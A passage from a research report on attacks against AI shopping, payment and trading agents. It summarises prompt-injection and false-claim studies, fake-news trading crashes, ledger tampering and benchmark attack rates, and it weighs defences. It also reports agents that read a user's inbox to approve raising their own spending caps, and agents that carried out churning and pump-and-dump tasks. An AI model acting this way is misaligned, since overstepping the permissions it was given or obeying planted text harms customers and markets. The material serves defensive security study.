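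| Marketplace | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared tool server | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |

With two threats in the marketplace test, a recall of 0.5 means one hit and one miss. Among the sub-agents, one of the misses was misleading context before signing, which is central to the camera attack. No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so the researchers used their own testbed, with flaws they had planted. A scanner often does better on flaws its makers know about than on someone else's system. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a payment company cannot tell from these figures how many of them its staff would have to investigate.

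The differences between what the three methods found are more informative than the totals. Only the source-code check found tampering with the arguments sent to tools in the system with separate tool servers, and only the test attacks revealed tools that ran before the customer had consented. A company that used only one of the three methods would have missed at least one of these problems.

### Red-teaming the first version

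In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (January 2026) reported attacks on a shopping agent that followed version 0.1 of the protocol. They asked the agent to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. Without the instruction, it never favoured an irrelevant product. In another attack, a malicious user asked for other people's stored details, and the agent disclosed them in two of ten trials.

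These trials show that choices can be manipulated even when the mandates are valid, but there were too few trials to estimate rates reliably. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues tested only one task and one model. The customer was also present and could have chosen another pair, so a top ranking did not guarantee a sale.

### Flaws that no better model can fix

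*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) separates semantic attacks, whose success depends on the language model, from structural attacks, which work whatever model the agent uses. The paper reports 33 structural flaws across three platforms, 14 of them in AP2 version 0.2. Of those 14, three occur only in Google's Python sample code, and eight occur in both the Python and the Go code. The other three are gaps in the specification, so an implementer could follow every rule and still have them.

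One flaw in both samples is a race condition. The software checks that a payment token is unused, then marks it as used. If two requests arrive between these steps, both pass the check and the payment goes through twice. In a test of this kind of flaw, two processes spent the same money twice in 30% of trials when the gap between the steps lasted 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it lasted 2 milliseconds. Louck's defence, a program that sits between agents and merchants, performs both steps as one indivisible operation, which reduced double spending to zero. It does not address misleading product text.

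Louck established most of the AP2 flaws by reading the code and tested only one with a live attack, against merchant tools that accept requests without checking who sent them. Sample code also isn't a production system, although companies often start from it.

The findings matter for the catalogue of 48 threats because Aviv and colleagues assume that implementations follow AP2's cryptographic rules, so attackers cannot get round the required checks. According to Louck, a certificate chain passes the check in Google's Python sample if the list of trusted authorities is empty. A threat model that assumes correct implementation would not cover that error. Some of the smaller flaws, such as mandates whose file names can collide, also have no obvious counterpart in the catalogue. A payment company therefore needs both a model of the protocol and a review of its own code.

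### Binding the decision to the mandate

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman, in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested three attacks on the sample code for version 0.2, all delivered through a merchant's product text. The first makes the agent look up another customer's payment details. The second corrupts the basket, for example by raising a price or adding an item. The third uses a factual claim instead of an instruction, for instance that the cheaper product is discontinued and a more expensive one has replaced it, and the agent recommends the expensive one.

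The attacks succeeded in 90%, 56% and 73.3% of trials respectively on small Gemini models of the type the sample agents use. These are rates for an attacker who has had time to practise. The first attack succeeded in 32% of trials initially and 90% after two rounds of rewording. The false claim succeeded in 73.3% of trials on a newer model than the one used for the other two attacks, and in 23.3% on the older model.

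Choosing a model that better resists the false claim helps, but customers cannot easily tell which models do. The claim succeeded against all seventeen Google models tested, including the most expensive type, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of trials. It succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% of trials, because that model tended to treat the claim as something to verify. The outcome also depends on how the text arrives. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials in which a user pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials in which the assistant fetched it from a web page.

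Louck and colleagues first examined AP2's own defence, the limits in the mandate. The sample agent for purchases with the customer present leaves these limits empty, and the software treats an empty list as no violation. The sample agent for purchases with the customer absent fills them in. The researchers therefore checked which baskets corrupted by various models such limits would have caught, and compared the results with their own defence, A-VIP. A-VIP records what the merchant displayed and uses ordinary software to compare the basket with that record.

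| Corruption | Cases | AP2's limits, if filled in | Comparison with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to another payee | 634 | Reject all | Rejects |
| Higher price than displayed | 534 | Reject all, if the ceiling equals the requested price | Rejects |
| Extra item, same total | 597 | Accept all | Rejects |
| More expensive product than necessary | 567 | Reject all under a tight ceiling, but may accept them under a generous one | Accepts |

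A-VIP also replaces the lookup by email address with a single-use token tied to the customer's login, so that the agent can't name anyone else's account. In tests, these controls blocked the first two attacks without rejecting a legitimate purchase. The comparison would probably also catch the increase in the camera's price from $50 to $80, if the agent had recorded the original listing. But A-VIP assumes that the shopping agent is honest, and AP2's security rules forbid implementers to assume this. Ordinary software would therefore have to keep that record where the model can't access it.

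The comparison cannot stop the false claim about a discontinued product, because the basket contains a real product at its displayed price. The comparison accepted all 68 baskets that the claim had corrupted. A-VIP's remaining safeguard asks the customer to confirm whenever the agent picks a more expensive product than one that would meet the request, unless she has stated a budget. This flagged all 68 corrupted baskets, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of better products, which were all the purchases without a stated budget. Customers may start to approve such requests without reading them if they see them often.

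A stated budget removes the interruptions, but the camera attack shows that the budget has to come from the customer, not from a mandate the merchant helped write. A merchant can still avoid triggering a question by pricing the promoted product the same as the cheapest alternative. The customer then pays the price she expected for a product she would not have chosen.

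## Trading agents: attackers who profit by moving the market

A thief who steals through a payment agent has to make it send money to an account that a bank can block. An attacker can instead profit from trading agents by betting against a company's shares, publishing false bad news about it, and waiting for agents that read the news to sell. Their selling pushes the price down, and the bet pays off. The attacker takes nothing directly from a victim's account, and the agents trade within their permissions.

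The usual bet is a short sale, in which the attacker borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return. Selling *q* shares at *p₀* and buying them back at *p₁* earns *q*(*p₀* − *p₁*), minus costs. An attacker can also profit from a price rise by buying first, publishing false good news, and selling to the agents that respond.

An attack tree for this kind of manipulation puts five steps under an AND node, meaning that all of them must happen for the attack to succeed. The attacker takes a position, the attacker publishes a false signal, enough agents act on it, the price moves before the truth comes out, and the attacker closes the position. Confirming payees and signing mandates protect payments, but they stop none of these steps.

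### The Emulex hoax

This attack is much older than trading agents. In August 2000, a 23-year-old student who had recently worked for Internet Wire, a distributor of press releases, sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian technology company, at an average of $80. The price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000, according to the complaint by the SEC (2000), the American markets regulator. He emailed Internet Wire a press release in Emulex's name, claiming that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, the chief executive had resigned, and a reported profit would become a loss.

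Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, according to the SEC's settlement announcement (2001). The Nasdaq exchange halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. Trading resumed later that day, and the shares closed at $105.75.

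The student bought back his borrowed shares just before the halt, for a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold after three days for a profit of more than $186,000. About three-quarters of his profit came from the recovery, so an investigator who looked only for short sellers would have missed most of it.

Investors lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001). That is more than 450 times what Jakob made. An attacker's profit depends on the size of their position, so it is a poor measure of the harm. His trades also left records, and the SEC went to court six days after the hoax.

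### Three surfaces and four measures

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, set out a threat model for trading agents called FARSIGHT. It has three threat surfaces:

- **Manipulated information.** The attacker can forge, delay or alter the news, posts and data that an agent reads, but cannot touch its prompts or its model.
- **Compromised agents.** The attacker sends input that overrides the agent's trading rules, misuses its tools or plants something in its memory.
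- **Agents that become attackers.** Agents already under the attacker's influence trade or send messages in ways that mislead other agents, trading programs and people.

An Emulex-style attack uses the first surface and then the third, because the false news moves some agents and their sales move everyone else.

FARSIGHT also has four measures of robustness, meaning how well an agent copes with a sudden market fall. Foresight is noticing warning signs before the fall. Reaction is halting risky orders without waiting for the language model. Loss containment is enforcing stop-losses and caps on exposure. Recovery is returning to stable operation afterwards. These measures would normally belong to reliability engineering, but they also matter for security because an attacker who can cause the fall can exploit an agent that handles it badly.

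One of the two ways harm spreads through the third surface is infection, in which an agent obeys a malicious message and passes it on. If *k* agents read each message and each one obeys and forwards it with probability *p*, one infected agent infects *kp* others on average, and the infection can keep growing only if *kp* is above 1. The most resistant model in one benchmark obeyed injected instructions in 10.7% of cases. If it also forwarded every message it obeyed, the infection could keep growing with ten readers per message, since 10 × 0.107 = 1.07.

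The other way does not require infecting any agents. An agent that sees a falling price may have its own sensible reasons to sell, even though the attacker caused the fall. A defence that searches for compromised agents will not find this agent, because it has not been compromised.

### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena narrowed 127 candidate papers to 15 that describe a trading agent in enough detail to rate. Two people separately rated each design against a checklist.

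| Robustness measure | Designs with partial credit | Designs with no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 5 | 10 |
| Reaction | 3 | 12 |
| Loss containment | 6 | 9 |
| Recovery | 7 | 8 |

No design earned full credit on any of the four criteria. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without calling the language model, and none requires the agent both to record where news came from and to confirm it with a second source. The security ratings are higher, but designs earned full marks only where they lacked the exposed part, such as a live connection to a market. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration.

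A missing mark means only that the paper does not describe a control, so Wang and Saxena audited the code of the seven designs that had an official release. None enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model, and two ran model-written code directly on the operator's computer. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contained neither.

None of the seven could place an order either, so the missing limits have not cost anyone money yet. The danger is that a developer will connect such a program to a brokerage account, assuming it includes the safeguards described in the paper.

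The ratings are harder to reproduce than one would expect from the checklist. The two people agreed on 126 of 135 ratings, but a language model's ratings in a parallel assessment differed from the human ones on 53% of judgments. Wang and Saxena reasonably conclude that detailed scoring still needs human experts. However, two people who agree can both be wrong, and ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases.

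The code audit also relied on a language model that had been shown the human ratings, which may have biased its results towards them. The most dependable findings are those a text search can confirm, such as the absence of any call to a broker.

### Three models read a fake headline

Wang and Saxena tested how agents would react to false news by giving three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a position of 300 shares and a series of market situations. Half of these included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a 2013 tweet in which hackers used the Associated Press's account to report explosions at the White House.

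| False news | Luna sells | DeepSeek sells | Gemini sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White House explosions, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Luna kept its shares after the two explosion reports, and its responses usually included a statement that the news needed confirmation, so even a cheap model can respond sceptically. But it sold every time after the Emulex release, which looked like an official company announcement.

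The 2013 tweet also shows a problem with testing on famous cases. The figures in the table come from a version that says "the President" where the original named Barack Obama. With the name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini seems to have memorised the event. A bank that tested its agent only on well-known hoaxes would overestimate how well the agent resists new ones.

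The models differed more when there was no news. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money. An agent like Luna can start a crash but won't deepen one that is under way, while an agent like DeepSeek can do both.

### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena then put agents that decide as these models did into a simulated market. It trades a single share worth $100 for one hour, in steps of one second. In each step, the price changes by

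Δ*p* = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise,

where λ, the effect of each share on the price, starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the market is volatile. Value traders, who know what the share is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the delay measured for TradingAgents, though the agents do not all decide at the same moment.

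If other traders sell *s* shares a second, the price *p* falls until the value traders are buying at the same rate, which happens when 80 × (100 − *p*) = *s*. The fall is therefore about *s*/80 dollars. In a test without agents, a large seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, or 2.5%, close to the 2.6% in the simulation.

The fake headline reaches about 373 of 400 agents. If they all sell, they sell 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second, and the formula gives a price fall of $5.83. They sell fewer shares than the large seller did, but more than twice as fast. The simulated price fell further, by about 9.6% on average, probably because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 and each block moves the price more as volatility rises.

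The researchers define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every headline run for all three models.

American exchanges have a rule for such cases, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the version for large stocks that the researchers simulated, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Trading never paused in 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the sales were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

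The study does not calculate the attacker's profit. Suppose an attacker sold 5,000 shares short at $100 and bought them back at an average of $94, for a gain of $30,000. Under the simulation's rules, buying them all at once at the most volatile moment would raise the price by $10 and wipe out the gain. Spreading the purchase over a minute would raise the price by only about $1. A thinly traded share is easier to crash, but the attacker can't take as large a position in it.

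### Why halts and loss limits worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. The fast halt freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and caps the position at 300 shares. Corroboration stops an agent from acting on news until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the sell-off, a large seller disposes of 220,000 shares in five minutes, and there is no false news.

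| Controls | Fake headline | Sell-off |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration only | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The fast halt works because the agents decide at different moments. The first few sales cause a sharp fall in the price, and the halt blocks the rest before they reach the market. The halt depends only on the price, so ordinary software can apply it without judging whether the news is true, and no headline can stop it from triggering.

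The loss limit is slower to help after a headline because the agents sell before any of them has lost 3%. With the limit in place, 6% of runs with a headline still crashed. The limit works well in the sell-off because DeepSeek agents sell on price alone mainly when they are losing money, and by then it has stopped them.

It matters that the limit stops the agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the position at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of automatic sales pushed more agents past the threshold, who then sold too.

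Corroboration completely prevents the headline crash but is easy to weaken. When a second outlet copied the false story and half of the 400 agents accepted it as confirmation, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. Checking the source's name would not have helped with the four real hoaxes, which arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

The fast halt also stops trading when nothing is wrong, about 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. The simulation applies the controls to every agent at once, but a single broker that adopted them would stop its own customers' agents while other firms' agents kept selling, so it might be reluctant to go first.

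### An attacker who can only post

In a second study, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) defined the weakest attacker they could: someone with a public social media account. This attacker does not know the agent's prompt or model and has no money to trade with. They model the agent as a function π(*m*, *x*) that takes market data *m* and text *x*, and returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and prices at which to take profits or cut losses. The attacker adds a post *a* to the text and succeeds if π(*m*, *x* + *a*) gives a different action or number of shares from π(*m*, *x*).

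The benchmark has 62 templates for false posts. Of these, 25 represent five manipulation techniques, and 37 imitate events that move share prices, such as takeovers and regulatory decisions. The researchers used most of them in about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Technique | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79% |
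| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has changed | 51% |
| Average of the five | 62% |
| Prompt injection, for comparison | 14% |

Without any added text, the agent's decision did not change in 150 repeated runs, so chance cannot explain these rates. The prompt injections included attempts to misuse tools, which this agent did not have. Excluding those attempts raises the rate for prompt injection to 16%.

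Like a forged invoice that an agent reads correctly and pays, a false post contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss it. Two templates changed the trading decision on all 15 shares every time. Removing the named source or the urgent wording from one of them reduced its success rate to zero, although the claim was the same. A filter can't just remove such wording, because true breaking news uses it too.

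Stronger models were still vulnerable. On a selection of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of cases and GPT-5 in 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item in a block marked as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46% of cases when the same items looked like ordinary headlines.

Using several agents helped only in some arrangements. When three analysts reported to a coordinator who passed a summary to the trader, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another, it was still 74%, because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false story.

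The 62% cannot be used directly to predict a crash, because a changed decision is not always a sale. Attacks on agents that already owned the share never counted as successes, because those agents were going to sell anyway. False good news worked better than false bad news in every matched pair. For example, a rumour of a friendly takeover succeeded in 78% of cases, while a report that the government had blocked one succeeded in 40%. Raising a price may therefore be easier than lowering it, but the FARSIGHT simulation tested only shocks that lower prices.

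Each successful post led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to place orders worth about $16,000. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their attacker cannot profit from this without capital and a broker. The Emulex hoaxer had both, and a way to publish. A realistic attacker model should include a modest brokerage account, which is not hard to get.

### Attacks on what an agent believes it owns

An attacker with access to a trading agent's systems does not need news to influence it. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) divide a trading agent into four surfaces: market intelligence, which gathers prices and news; strategy formulation, which makes the plan; portfolio and ledger handling, which records what the agent owns; and trade execution, which places orders. They replayed one month of prices for about 100 Nasdaq-100 stocks and gave each agent $5,000. Adaptive agents chose their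 own tools and steps, while procedural agents followed a fixed sequence.

| Attack | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Reversed signals in the prompt | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| False trades added to the stored record | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| False report of current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

The last attack changed only what the agent saw when it checked its holdings. A false record always showed the adaptive agent that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. The procedural agent's record always showed that it owned some, so it kept selling shares it no longer had and built up a short position while the market rose. The procedural agent was otherwise the more cautious of the two, but nothing in its fixed steps led it to question the record. Ordinary software could catch this by comparing the agent's view of its holdings with the broker's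 records before each order.

False news reduced the adaptive agent's return to 5.3%, from 11.6% with genuine news. The procedural agent earned 5.8% with false news, but Yan and colleagues report no matching run with genuine news, so that figure doesn't show how much the false news affected it. Their experiments cover the first three surfaces but not trade execution. They also leave out trading fees, which matter because the reversed signals increased the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391.

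The adaptive agent with the false holdings made more money than it did without the attack, because it had bought heavily into a share that happened to rise. Wang and Saxena also fed an agent false good news day after day, and it ended an average of $1,309 ahead of an agent left alone, though with larger losses along the way. A broker that looks for attacks by watching for losses would miss both cases.

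These attacks harm one account at a time unless the attacker compromises something many agents use, such as a data tool. An attacker who could make thousands of agents keep buying the same stock would control enough orders to move its price, and would know about those orders in advance.

### From simulation to real markets

Inferring a real crash from 400 simulated agents depends on agents behaving alike. There is some reason to expect this, since 14 of the 15 designs read news and 12 used models from the GPT-4 family. Different models also make similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite research on more than 350 language models, which found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. People in a market normally disagree about the news, so some are willing to buy when others want to sell.

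The researchers tested how much similarity the crash requires.

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crash with 200 agents | Runs that crash with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None, all DeepSeek | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models hardly helps, since all three usually sell on this headline. Giving the agents different investment styles or splitting their orders raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Varying how often the agents make decisions helps most, though 600 agents with varied timing still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Real agents are likely to vary in timing, because their owners use different software and schedules.

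The position sizes are a weaker point. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one share, which is a lot for a small investor. Wang and Saxena calculate that in a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents, or about 1% of the agent-run accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, would be enough to cause a crash. If the average account held $3,000 of the share, a similar volume of sales would require about 15,000 accounts, or 10% of the total, all owning the same share. That seems unlikely for a share chosen at random, but an attacker can choose one that is popular with small investors and thinly traded.

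The simulation also lacks human traders who are unsure what to believe. Its value traders always know that the share is worth $100, so they start buying as soon as the price falls. Nobody had that certainty in the Emulex hoax, and the price fell by 59%, much further than in the simulated headline crashes. The simulation may therefore underestimate how far believable false news can push a price down. But professional traders with fast programs might buy more aggressively than the simulated value traders and stop a small crash early.

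The same assumption affects the evidence for the controls. A ten-minute halt works in the simulation partly because the value traders bring the price back while the agents wait. Emulex shares recovered after the company denied the story. If a halt ended before anyone could establish the truth, the agents might still sell, ten minutes later. Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news, which lowered the share's real value by 8%. Investors did better with the controls than without them, but the value traders knew the new value in that test as well.

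The hoax supports the basic mechanism, since one false document and a small short position were enough to cause $110 million of losses without any language model. Emulex had 43 minutes between the press release and the headline when it might have noticed the forgery, and Nasdaq stopped trading 16 minutes after the headline. Agents that read press releases directly could remove the 43-minute delay. The simulated crash was over within minutes of the headline, so a halt that waits for the company to call the exchange would come too late.

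Simulations cannot establish how alike real agents are, but brokers could find out from their own records, which show how many agents hold the same share and how close together in time they sell when news breaks.

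## Checking a threat model against red-team tests and real attacks

A threat model predicts which attacks could work. A bank can check these predictions by red-teaming its own system and by comparing them with what criminals later do.

### Turning a threat into a test

To test a threat, the bank sets up a scenario with accounts, balances and a task for the agent. It gives the attacker only the access that the threat model assumes, and chooses a success condition that ordinary software can check in the system's records afterwards. The table shows these choices for three threats to a bill-paying agent.

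| Threat | Attacker's access | Scenario | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted invoice redirects a payment | Can email the customer | The customer asks the agent to pay this month's bills | A completed payment to an account outside the approved list |
| A thief's account replaces the plumber's in memory | Can email the customer | The agent files new invoices but pays nothing | The plumber's stored account number has changed |
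| The agent raises its own spending limit | No attacker | The customer asks for something that costs more than the limit | The limit is higher than the customer set it |

The memory attack can succeed before any money moves, so the bank should count it separately from thefts.

The choice of success condition can greatly change the result. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks against 14 models. People had written the attacks for a public contest, with a $6,500 prize pool, to get money out of a payment agent. On the three contest levels that permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models requested a payment in 28,543 of 76,842 runs (37%), but money reached a forbidden recipient in only 140 runs (0.18%). Most of the requests came from a level whose rules allowed documented transfers to one approved payee, so counting every request as a successful attack would have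 overstated the rate by a factor of about 200.

Many tests use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Uchibeke compared the verdicts of two such judges with the record of executed transfers. One judge recognised 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes and the other 64.4%. For payments, reading the record is easier and more reliable than using a judge.

### One attempt or many

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the success condition:

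ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *sᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and *sᵢ* is 1 if attempt *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Suppose a bank tries ten wordings of a planted invoice ten times each, and 10 of the 100 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 10%, but this could mean every wording works one time in ten, or one wording always works and the other nine never work. The table shows a thief's chance of success against one customer in each case.

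| What the thief does | Every wording works 10% of the time | One wording always works |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one invoice with a random wording | 10% | 10% |
| Sends ten invoices, one with each wording | 65% | 100% |
| Tests the wordings on his own account, then sends the best | 10% | 100% |

A thief can also rewrite a wording that fails, which worked well for Louck and colleagues against AP2's sample agents.

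The contest attacks resemble the right-hand column. Two of the 790 contest sessions at the three levels produced half of the forbidden transfers. Attacks that worked on one model also tended to fail on others. Of 2,809 attacks replayed, 73 beat at least one model and one beat five. People had written them for the contest's own agent, so an attacker who adapted to a particular model would probably do better than the replays suggest.

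Even a measured success rate of zero has a margin of error. When Uchibeke put a check outside the model between the agent and the payment tool, none of 69,297 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient. But attempts by one person resemble one another, so it is safer to count sessions than runs. By a common rule, the upper limit on the true success rate after zero successes in *S* independent trials is about 3/*S*, with 95% confidence, or 0.38% for 790 sessions. Uchibeke's company developed the check, but it has released the data and the scoring code.

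### FinVault

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark for financial agents. It simulates 31 tasks, such as approving personal loans and reviewing international transfers, with databases that the agent can change. The researchers derived 107 weaknesses from real regulatory violations, including fraudulent approvals and ways of hiding an action from auditors. They attacked each weakness with eight techniques, making 856 attacks, and used 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms.

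Each weakness has its own trigger conditions. An attack succeeds if the agent's tool call, the system's state and the conversation all meet at least one of them. The table gives the results for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Weaknesses where at least one technique worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
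| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last two rows show why the number of attempts matters. Haiku was the safest model against a single attempt, but Sonnet was safer against someone who tried all eight techniques. If each technique had an independent 6.7% chance of working on Haiku, at least one would have worked on 43% of the weaknesses. The actual figure was 26%, so the successes clustered on certain weaknesses, which a bank could fix one by one.

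Assigning the model a role worked best, with an average success rate of 33% across the ten models, and encoding the request to disguise it worked worst, at 21%. Yang and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that attacks adapted to finance are more effective than technical ones. The two techniques they class as adapted to finance, impersonating an authority and appealing to emotion, averaged 26%, while prompt injection and general jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) each averaged 27%.

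The comparison of business areas is also weak. Yang and colleagues describe insurance as the most vulnerable area for most models, but it had the highest rate for only three of the ten. Their scenario list also puts insurance claim review and suspicious transaction analysis under credit, so it is unclear what the areas measure.

FinVault mostly simulates a dishonest customer, because its attacks arrive as user requests. It provides little evidence about a stranger who hides instructions in an invoice. FinVault's attacks are also fixed in advance, so they don't show what a persistent customer could achieve by learning from each refusal.

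### Attacks that look like the customer's own task

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides working copies of services such as PayPal, Robinhood and Gmail. Its finance tests, published in May, contain 200 attacks in which an outsider interferes with an honest user's task and 200 in which the user is the attacker.

An automated red-teaming agent wrote the attacks. It had up to ten rounds of rewriting to find a version that worked on an agent running GPT-5.1, and the researchers then replayed selected attacks on other agents. The rewriting was essential, because when the researchers simply stated the harmful goal, eight of nine combinations of model and agent software refused every time, and the ninth, with Gemini 3 Pro, complied in 2.5% of cases.

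| Model and agent software | Attacks by an outsider | Attacks by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 60.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 54.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.4% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 15.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.6% | 4.0% |

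A bank has to test the whole agent, because in the two rows for GPT-5.2, different software around the same model roughly halved the success rate of attacks by the user. Doing the job well did not make an agent safe either. GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's software and Claude Opus 4.6 both completed about 97% of the legitimate financial tasks.

Outsiders did best when the harmful action closely resembled the one the customer wanted. Attacks that increased the quantity in an order succeeded in 41% of cases on average, and those that switched an order between buying and selling in 39%. Attempts to take over the whole portfolio succeeded in only 3%. An agent that has to buy 12 shares will call the trading tool anyway, so the attacker needs to change only one number. A threat model that lists only "unauthorised trade" would miss this difference. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each part of an order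 with the user's original request, which would catch the changed number without anyone judging the attacker's story.

The attacker's access mattered even more. For GPT models on OpenAI's software, attacks that put false statements in a tool's description succeeded in 47% to 55% of cases, compared with 1% to 4% for attacks that only planted text in the surroundings, such as web pages. Changing a tool description requires control over a supplier or a plug-in, while many people can post on a website. An overall success rate of 40% therefore combines results for two kinds of attacker that need separate entries in the threat model. A bank that writes and protects its own tools would mostly face the weaker kind of attacker.

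When the user was the attacker, schemes that used ordinary-looking trades succeeded most often. GPT-5.2 carried out every churning task (a broker trading excessively to generate fees) and 80% of the pump-and-dump tasks (buying a share, talking up its price and selling). No agent helped with a scam that required it to write a message impersonating a government official. Each category seems to contain only about ten tasks, so the percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

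Some failed attacks also did harm. In one pump-and-dump task, GPT-5.2 made six trades before it stopped and gave a safety warning. The benchmark still counts this as a failed attack, because an attack succeeds only if the attacker fully achieves the goal. In contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 made a harmful tool call in only 5.2% of the failed attacks against it. A bank should therefore record the money lost in every attempt, including failed ones.

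The rates in the table do not estimate how often a criminal would succeed. The researchers kept attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.1, so the rates are higher than they would be for a random set of attacks. But they did not rewrite the attacks for the other models, so an attacker who concentrated on Claude might succeed more often than the low rates indicate.

### Agents that lift their own spending caps

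In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* reported that nine of ten frontier models had bypassed users' policies to raise spending caps. The headline misdescribes this result, because no attacker was present and raising a cap does not transfer money.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, gave agents a cryptocurrency wallet and a task that the wallet's spending cap blocked. Raising the cap required a one-time code, which the wallet provider emailed to the user. The agents had access to the user's inbox, so they could request the code, read it and approve the change themselves.

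The first version of the paper reported that nine of ten models did this unprompted. In a separate experiment, the agents only had to summarise an inbox, but an attacker had planted emails telling them to remove the cap. Seven of the ten models complied. These figures count models that did it at least once and don't measure how often each one did it, but both routes clearly work on many models.

A team that tested only hostile inputs would have found the second route and missed the first. A data-flow diagram could have revealed the flaw behind both. The code was supposed to cross a trust boundary between the wallet and a person, but the agent had access to the inbox, which put it on the person's side of that boundary.

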